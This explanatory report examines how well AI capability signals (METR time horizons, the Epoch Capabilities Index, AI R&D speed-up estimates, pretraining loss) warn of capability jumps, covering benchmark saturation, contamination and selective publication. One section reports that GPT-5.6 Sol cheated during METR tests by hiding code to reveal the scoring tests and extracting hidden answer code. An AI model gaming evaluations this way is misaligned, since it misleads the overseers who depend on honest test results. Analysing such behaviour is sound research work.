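METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California that tests AI models, publishes the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. METR pays experienced professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the successful times to get each task's length.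 It then runs the model six times on every task and fits a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵝ),

where *t* is the task's length, *H* is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *H* is eight hours and β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on two-hour tasks and 20% of the time on 32-hour tasks.

A model with a two-hour horizon may have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

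Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. METR needed the new set because its old tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The update also found that models did much worse on work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

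The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, including the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. At the current pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months, so an alarm set at a particular horizon could go off that much too early or too late.

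### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines the scores of many benchmarks on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A plain average wouldn't work, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have taken all of them. The solution is to estimate the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties together. For a similar index built from mathematics questions, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used the formula

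chance of a correct answer = σ(*a* × (ability − difficulty)),

where σ turns any number into a probability and *a* measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 on the scale, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 154, in Epoch AI's table of scores up to December 2025. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

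A high score on the index doesn't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Some developers' safety policies now include a capability threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, alongside thresholds for dangers such as cyberattacks. Sarma and colleagues call this speed-up the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains, since faster research now should produce better models later. But developers own most of the useful data, such as internal productivity figures.

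Outsiders can measure part of AI's effect on research speed by experiment. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours of working time to make a model-training program run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot used a single task, and because it compared two AI models, it doesn't measure the speed-up over working without AI.

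METR got much closer to the source in a study of Anthropic itself. Its staff worked there for 11 weeks up to late October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this:

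| Analysis | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further within a year.

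Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been one step up, with the Claude Mythos model, and no change in the underlying pace. The data on internal models made that argument hard to defend. People who rely on published scores may therefore notice an acceleration later than the company causing it.

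### What a recession forecaster would ask

Harvey's yield curve is used to predict recessions, which have official dates to check it against. The AI signals mostly lack both a defined event to predict and an official record of when it occurred.

| Signal | What it measures | Event it should warn of | Known lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Length of coding tasks that models can do now | None stated | None |
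| Epoch Capabilities Index | Current performance on many benchmarks | None stated | None |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Current skill in one risky area | A model reaching a capability threshold | Not established |
| Speed-up of AI research | Current pace of research or progress | Faster gains in later models | Not established |

Nobody can calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate for any of these signals, because there is no agreed list of past capability jumps and therefore no way to identify the periods without a jump.

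The time horizon and the Epoch index resemble the Sahm rule, which detects a recession that has already begun. People turn them into forecasts by extending the trend, but these forecasts can't predict a capability jump because a jump is a departure from the trend.

Whether progress looks like a jump also depends on the scale used to measure it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The first increase could look like a capability jump on METR's chart but like ordinary progress on a scale of difficulty.

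A jump in test scores might not mean a jump in practical usefulness. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index with company data on real research work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those seen inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Some gap is expected because real research is messier than METR's tasks, but with a gap this large, a list of benchmark jumps could share few entries with a list of jumps in useful work.

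### Scoring the signals on 2024

The best candidate for a past jump in AI capability is the acceleration of 2024. Epoch AI tested for it on four measures by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checking how well they predicted the next six months. On three of the measures, assuming a constant rate of progress predicted less well than fitting separate trends to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and to other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so it is unclear from these data whether the change was sudden.

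| Measure | Estimated start of faster growth | Early public report of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | October 2024 | March 2025, as a possibility | 5 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | April 2024 | December 2025 or later | At least 20 months |
| Index of mathematics questions | With the reasoning models of 2024 | April 2026 | More than a year |
| WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks | No acceleration found | – | – |

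None of the measures gave any lead time. METR raised the possibility of a faster trend in the same month it introduced the time horizon. By August 2025 the evidence was a little stronger. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the time horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

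The dates in the table are rough. The first reasoning models in Epoch AI's data appeared in September 2024, five months after the estimated break in the index, so either the break came later than April or something other than reasoning models started it. WeirdML may not show the acceleration because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers hadn't trained their models for. It also has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

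This version of the index could not have existed before August 2025, when GPT-5, which fixes one end of its scale, came out. In hindsight, the index moved fairly quickly. Its best score rose by 6.5 points in the 14 months to May 2024 and by 10 points in the next seven. Someone with these scores in December 2024 might have noticed the change, although the margins of error on the early scores are several points wide. As with the recalculated Leading Economic Index, the index's history makes it look like a better guide than anyone had at the time.

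None of these analyses cites anyone who predicted the acceleration before it began, and the forecasts made afterwards have a mixed record. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. The warning was therefore a false alarm for August 2025, though Greenblatt had offered it only as a possibility. But Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours roughly six months later, so the warning would count as a hit if the window were a year longer. The choice of window matters as much here as it did for the yield curve's inversion in 2006.

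Forecasters have since been surprised in the other direction, by faster progress than they expected. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called that prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The Opus 4.6 estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the original prediction, although it comes from different tasks. Greenblatt's forecast for research did worse. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's main estimate for Anthropic.

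### The alarms developers have raised

In spring 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning alert threshold" for help with cyberattacks. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes this warning from the model card, a document published with a model. Google thought a revised version might reach the capability threshold itself within a few months, and it sped up work on safeguards. About eight months later, in November, the model card for Gemini 3 Pro reported that the new model hadn't reached any of the company's capability thresholds in Google's own tests. This doesn't prove the warning wrong, because Google had only said that reaching the threshold was possible.

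In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against theft of the model and attempts to bypass its restrictions. The company's tests had found substantially greater risk in some steps towards acquiring biological weapons. Anthropic described the safeguards as a precaution, since it hadn't established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold but could no longer rule it out. Acting at that point reduced the potential harm from a missed event but risked a false alarm, and we can't tell from the safeguards alone whether the alarm was false.

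Anthropic's warning threshold for AI research is harder to interpret. One way to meet it is for the company to make two years of progress, measured at the baseline rate, in a single year, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the speedup. Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough, because progress also depends on things like computing power. The policy also counts a doubling of the rate of progress that the company expects but hasn't yet seen.

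In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that the acceleration was still below a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

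The company changed its position in the documents for its stock-market listing. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred in the past.
- On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

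The 2 November addition comes closest in this record to a confirmed miss. The announcement eight days later was an attempt to avoid another miss, because benchmark trends show faster research only after it has produced a model.

A day before the announcement, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called this judgment uncertain. METR (2026) had evaluated the model before release and found it a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. The system card and the filing are compatible, since the card assessed one model and the filing assessed where the company was heading. But the filing is nearly impossible to score as a warning because, as Zinner notes, it doesn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it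 expected, or when. Anthropic promised further reports, and at the end of November it announced a delay in training its next model.

The companies wrote the thresholds for all three alarms and held most of the evidence behind them. None of the alarms has yet had an outcome that would let an outsider confidently call it a hit or a false alarm.

### Why detection can come late

Even an honest company with good tests may notice a dangerous ability late. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled this by placing dangerous abilities on a scale from 0 to 10. Tests at each level have some chance of revealing that a model has reached it, and a test above the model's true ability always fails. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test reveals. If a model has passed a capability threshold, then

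chance of missing it = exp(−total sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the model's ability).

Bova and colleagues compared two sets of tests for detecting when an AI's ability crosses level 5, one set four times as sensitive as the other. In their comparison, ability rises by one level per time step. With equal testing effort at every level, the average delay before detection is 0.5 steps for the more sensitive tests and 1.5 for the less sensitive ones. The chance that the crossing is still undetected when ability reaches level 10 depends heavily on how testing effort is distributed across levels.

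| | Strong tests | Weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| Equal effort at every level | Almost none | Just under 10% |
| Very little testing above level 6 | About 10% | 40% |
| The same, with the threshold moved into the barely tested range | Over 80% | Over 80% |

Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 per level reproduce these figures. With equal effort, the weak tests have a total sensitivity of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 above the threshold, so the chance of missing a crossing is exp(−2.5), or about 8%. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the total falls to 0.5 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.9, and the chance of a miss rises to exp(−0.9), or about 41%. Raising a capability threshold without writing harder tests can therefore make a crossing much easier to miss.

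Suppose a company sets an earlier alarm threshold, at level 3, to warn of a danger at level 5. By the same formula, the weak tests would detect the crossing of level 3 before models reached level 5 about 63% of the time, and the strong tests 98%. Both figures assume that ability rises gradually, without a jump past both levels at once.

The numbers are illustrative because nobody knows how sensitive real tests are. Bova and colleagues also assume that a test never reports an ability that the model lacks, so extra tests appear to have no downside except the work of writing them. But if each of 20 independent tests had a 2% chance of a false positive, at least one would wrongly raise the alarm for 33% of harmless models. To find out how real tests compare, evaluators would have to run them on models known to be harmless and publish the false-positive rate.

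## What happened to AI benchmarks and time horizons once developers watched them

AI developers follow public benchmarks closely because a high score can attract customers. They can often raise their scores, since many benchmarks' questions are public. But a benchmark can also stop working as a warning when nobody has tried to influence its scores, so it helps to separate saturation, contamination and training towards the test.

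### Three ways a score can mislead

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the test came out in 2020, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. A much more capable model could gain only a few points, so the test wouldn't reveal a capability jump.

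Contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers get into a model's training data, so the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, where people post and discuss benchmark questions.

Training towards the test means practising on tasks like the ones in it. If a benchmark contains cybersecurity exercises, a developer can pay people to write hundreds of similar ones. The model then gets better at such exercises, so its score is misleading only if people take it as a sign of some broader ability that has improved less.

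Comparing different sets of questions can help distinguish between contamination and training towards the test. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a 100-question test. If 20 of the answers leak and the model recalls them all, it will score 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. The last row of the table shows how practice on similar tasks might affect the score.

| | Public test | New questions of the same kind | Other kinds of work |
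|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After 20 answers leak | 68% | 60% | 60% |
| After practice on similar tasks | 75% | 75% | 62% |

New questions expose the leak but not the practice, which shows up only when someone tests the model on a different kind of work.

### The few tasks behind the 2025 results

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is the best-known case. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using a collection of software tasks called HCAST, a few AI research problems called RE-Bench, and 66 very short tasks.

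Critics noticed that few of these tasks mattered at any one time. For most of 2025 the leading models had horizons between one and four hours, and only 14 tasks were in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when the chart first appeared, succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks that took people one to two hours, yet its horizon was 59 minutes. It failed all six tasks that took two to four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests, and those failures lowered the fitted curve.

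By a rough calculation, a few tasks could move the chart by months. Going from a one-hour horizon to a four-hour one takes two doublings. If a model's horizon climbs through that range as it solves the 14 tasks, each task adds a seventh of a doubling, or about 10%. A developer that trained its model to solve five more of them would raise the horizon by about 64%, equal to roughly three months of progress at the 2025 pace. The developer wouldn't have needed to see the tasks, because HCAST's published task descriptions gave the topic of each one.

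None of the critics showed that a company had done this. Developers also had commercial reasons to train models on programming and machine learning, which most of the tasks test.

In a January reply published by METR (2026), one of the chart's main authors agreed that people read too much into single results. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. But the author defended the long-run trend, a doubling every six or seven months. Task lengths in the set differ by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even a sizeable error in one part of the range has little effect on that trend.

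This is a good defence of the trend, but it doesn't help someone who wants warning of a capability jump. A jump would first appear as one or two models well above the trend, and METR advises people not to trust those readings. The reply also mentions a colleague's concern that most of the longer tasks had no timed human attempts. If METR had misjudged how long those tasks take people, it could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

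### When the tasks became too easy

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged task set that added longer tasks and, as *METR Time Horizons* notes, removed flawed ones. With the new set, Opus 4.5's horizon rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The choice of tasks therefore changed the apparent pace of progress considerably. ErnestScribbler's later finding that the doubling time is stable doesn't contradict this, because that analysis varied the human completion times, not the tasks.

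METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to February, already described the new task set as nearly saturated. Saturation bunches scores near the maximum on an ordinary test, but it makes METR's estimates very uncertain, because there are too few failed tasks to set an upper limit on a model's ability. So the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20.

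Horizon estimates also depended on the statistical method. In March, METR (2026) said that correcting a mistake in its curve-fitting had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Other reasonable curves would lower them by up to 35%. A model could even get a shorter horizon by performing better. When the analyst changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because without failures on easy tasks the fitted curve became steeper and reached 50% success at a shorter task length.

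This can produce a false alarm even though none of it is gaming. Opus 4.6's time horizon was about twice that of the previous leader, released two months earlier. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and some that were more open-ended. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people on one of these, which required them to score philosophical arguments.

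Adding longer tasks to the test is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can spare a month. If horizons double every 3.6 months, making the hardest tasks twice as long keeps the test useful for only another 3.6 months.

### Public and private questions

The best way to look for contamination is to compare a model's scores on public questions with its scores on questions that developers can't have seen. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues wrote new problems to match a popular public set in style and difficulty. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, but many of the leading models showed little sign of a drop.

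METR made a similar comparison with its own tasks. Of the 228 tasks in the enlarged set, 34 are public, including 28 of the 157 from HCAST and all five from RE-Bench. The public tasks come with a request not to train on them. Excluding them changed most models' horizons by no more than 5–10%, and some models did better without them.

The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one of those problems and from 25% to 100% on another. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. In RE-Bench problems the model has to make a program faster or better, and Opus 4.6 also did unusually well on other tasks of that type. METR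 suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

Five problems are too few to settle the question. But even if the whole 40% came from leaked answers, that would equal less than three months of progress at the current pace, so contamination doesn't seem to have distorted the chart much. The comparison can't detect training towards the test, though, because the private tasks are the same kind as the public ones.

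Models can also raise their scores by cheating during the test. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how evaluators detected and counted its cheating. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up, although it notes that the wording of the instructions can affect the rate.

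This could be a side effect of training. If developers reward a model for every answer that passes an automatic check, the model may learn to pass the check by whatever means work. A more capable model may also find more ways to cheat, so the error could grow along with the ability METR wants to measure.

### Publishing only the best result

A developer can also inflate its score by choosing which results to publish. Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the score they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

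Scores based on a limited number of votes are partly luck. If 27 versions are equally good, the highest score among them will be about two standard errors too high on average.

Companies whose models appear often on the leaderboard also collect more of its data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had received 30% between them. In an experiment, training on such data raised a model's success on similar questions by up to 112%. The experiment did not measure how much any company had actually gained. The leaderboard also measures which answers people like, so it was never a good guide to dangerous abilities.

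### The gap between benchmarks and work inside the companies

Naam reported the largest discrepancy. At an 80% success rate, benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as internal ones for the same OpenAI models, and 41 times as long for Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own work and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply that OpenAI's models could reliably do research tasks of only about 12 minutes, and Google's only about 9 minutes.

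Much of the 133-fold gap may come from the extrapolation, because Naam's benchmark figure was converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than measured by METR. METR's best result in November was 27 hours at a 50% success rate. Horizons at an 80% success rate are much shorter, only about a tenth as long for Opus 4.6. If that ratio holds for the newest models, their 80% horizon on METR's tasks is a little under three hours, or about 13 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

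OpenAI's data suggest a gap of about the same size at a 50% success rate. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. Their 50% horizon is therefore probably around two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's best figure. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ.

Naam lists three objections from critics: the Epoch index may be the wrong measure, Anthropic's models may be far ahead of the others, and some of the companies' internal tasks may be impossible. If 15% of those tasks were impossible because the instructions were wrong or something was missing, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With METR's formula and a slope (β) of 0.6, which roughly fits Opus 4.6, this would cut the 80% horizon by a factor of ten but the 50% horizon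 by only 45%, so a comparison at 50% is safer.

### Gaming or messy work

Even a tenfold gap is far larger than any difference found between public and private tasks, so contamination can't explain most of it. Most of the gap probably comes from the difference between tidy and messy work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. Research at a company often depends on earlier conversations or a large body of existing code, and people may disagree about whether it was done well.

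METR found that models did worse on its messier tasks, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that no model's success rate exceeded 30% on the messiest half. METR later found that performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The type of task matters just as much. When METR applied its method to tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a computer, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. Inside OpenAI, according to Udinmwen, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference (running trained models).

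But the difference between tidy and messy tasks is connected to how developers train models. If a computer can score a task for a benchmark, it can also score it for training, so developers can improve models fastest at the type of work that benchmarks measure. METR points out that to make scorable tasks that don't overstate practical ability, evaluators would have to build more realistic training environments than the companies do.

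This would also help to explain why, according to Naam, the gap is growing. OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. Training on tasks with checkable answers, which produces useful programming skills, would be enough to widen the gap even if no company had aimed at METR's chart. The available data can't distinguish this from deliberate training towards the benchmark, since both would raise scores on private tasks of the same kind.

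### When two charts agree

The 2024 acceleration appears in both METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the two measures could share an error, which would make their agreement weaker confirmation. Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which it found an acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, which developers had targeted and where computers can easily check answers. Training on such tasks would raise all three measures at about the same time, whether or not models improved as quickly at anything else.

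Test designers also respond to what models can do. METR says it mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. If other benchmark designers do the same, each generation of tests depends partly on the models of its time. If new benchmarks cover a narrower range of difficulty than old ones, a small improvement in a model would take it from a very low score to a very high one. The Epoch index can correct for this only if scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve as ability rises, and they follow it only approximately.

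The choice of scale also affects how fast progress looks. Suppose a benchmark's tasks are spread evenly over ten doublings in length, from one minute to about 17 hours. A model that solves the easiest 60% has a horizon of 64 minutes, and one that solves the easiest 70% has a horizon of 128 minutes. Every ten points on the score double the horizon, so a steady rise in the score becomes exponential growth in the horizon. One reanalysis recovered METR's trend using only the models' overall scores and the spread of task lengths. If every extra hour of horizon represented the same gain in ability, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have been larger than all earlier progress in AI combined.

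The acceleration may still have been real, but two rising charts may be little more evidence for it than one, just as an inverted yield curve and a fall in the Leading Economic Index partly repeat the same signal. METR's study of Anthropic partly has the same problem, because its main estimate also relied on a version of the Epoch index.

### Which way the errors lean

Contamination, cheating, selective publication and training towards the test all push public scores up. If someone sets an alarm at a particular time horizon, it will go off too early by

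log₂(inflation factor) × doubling time.

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the 40% drop for Opus 4.6 means the alarm comes 2.7 months early. If the alarm is meant to mark when AI can do real research tasks of that length, the tenfold gap makes it a year early, or more if practical ability is growing more slowly than the benchmark. When high scores help sell products, errors therefore tend to be false alarms.

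A false capability jump appears when score inflation suddenly increases, for instance because a developer starts training on a new type of task between one model and the next. Steady inflation doesn't create one by itself, because it raises every model's score by the same proportion and leaves the growth rate unchanged. A real jump can also go unnoticed because of saturation, when a developer's earlier models had already answered nearly every question, even if the developer has no wish to hide anything.

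## The proposal to limit training by a text-prediction score

Most evidence on how publicity affects AI benchmarks comes from tests that developers were already competing on. With pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, the effect can be studied from the start, because companies had mostly kept their figures secret. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a chart of the company's figures going back to GPT-3.5 and proposed using the measure to help limit future models. OpenAI trained the models on the chart before it had any such limit to meet, so they provide a baseline for comparison with later models.

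### How the score works

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text. In the second stage, which is largely reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing code, and developers reward good results. Pretraining loss describes the model after the first stage only.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. A researcher runs the model on a text, notes the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and takes

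loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token).

Suppose the model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.77. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.15. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.15 equally likely tokens. Loss is therefore also called log-perplexity, and lower values mean better predictions.

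A lower loss doesn't always mean more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more accurate model can have a higher perplexity if its confidence has grown too much. Suppose one model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and is always 70% sure, while another answers 85% correctly but is always 99% sure. The second model is more accurate but has a higher loss, 0.70 versus 0.53, because a wrong answer given with 99% confidence adds much more to the loss than one given with 70% confidence.

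The loss also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If the negative logarithms for a passage add up to 120, the loss is 1.0 for a model that splits the passage into 120 tokens and 0.75 for one that splits it into 160. David Manheim, co-author of the classification of Goodhart's law, points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this wouldn't be hard.

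### Pachocki's reasons

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly harness that intelligence. He acknowledges that publishing the figures would help competitors, but thinks the need for shared safety measures is urgent enough to justify it.

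*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists some practical advantages of using loss as a measure. Loss sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark. It might also signal abilities that nobody has tested for yet, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. That would give it some lead time, which the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index lack.

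OpenAI's loss was 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model in November. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He based this range on recent progress. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens, but that value has no special mathematical significance. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. An alarm set at 0.70 might therefore warn of a capability jump without showing which danger to prepare for.

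Pachocki also expects the main methods of checking models' behaviour to become less reliable in that range. He proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as having a replacement for today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. He didn't propose a number for the first limit or name anyone to enforce it.

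### The change in early 2026

Two days later, METR published an analysis of the figures. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) reported that OpenAI had given the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of held-out data from its own codebase. They fitted two straight lines to the losses, which showed a fall of about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

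The difference greatly affects the warning. Starting from the unreleased model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach Pachocki's range between February and March 2027 at the faster rate, or between spring 2028 and spring 2029 at the older rate.

According to 机器之心, METR put the acceleration at between 4 and 10 times but cautioned that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index hadn't sped up nearly as much. A given fall in loss therefore doesn't translate into a fixed gain in ability.

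The change may also be specific to OpenAI. The pseudonymous writer gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the faster rate was partly a one-off, and extending it into 2027 would trigger an alarm too early.

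Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that the held-out set is small. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI didn't adjust for GPT-4o splitting text into tokens differently from GPT-4. That could distort the early part of the curve, but it can't explain a change that came almost two years later.

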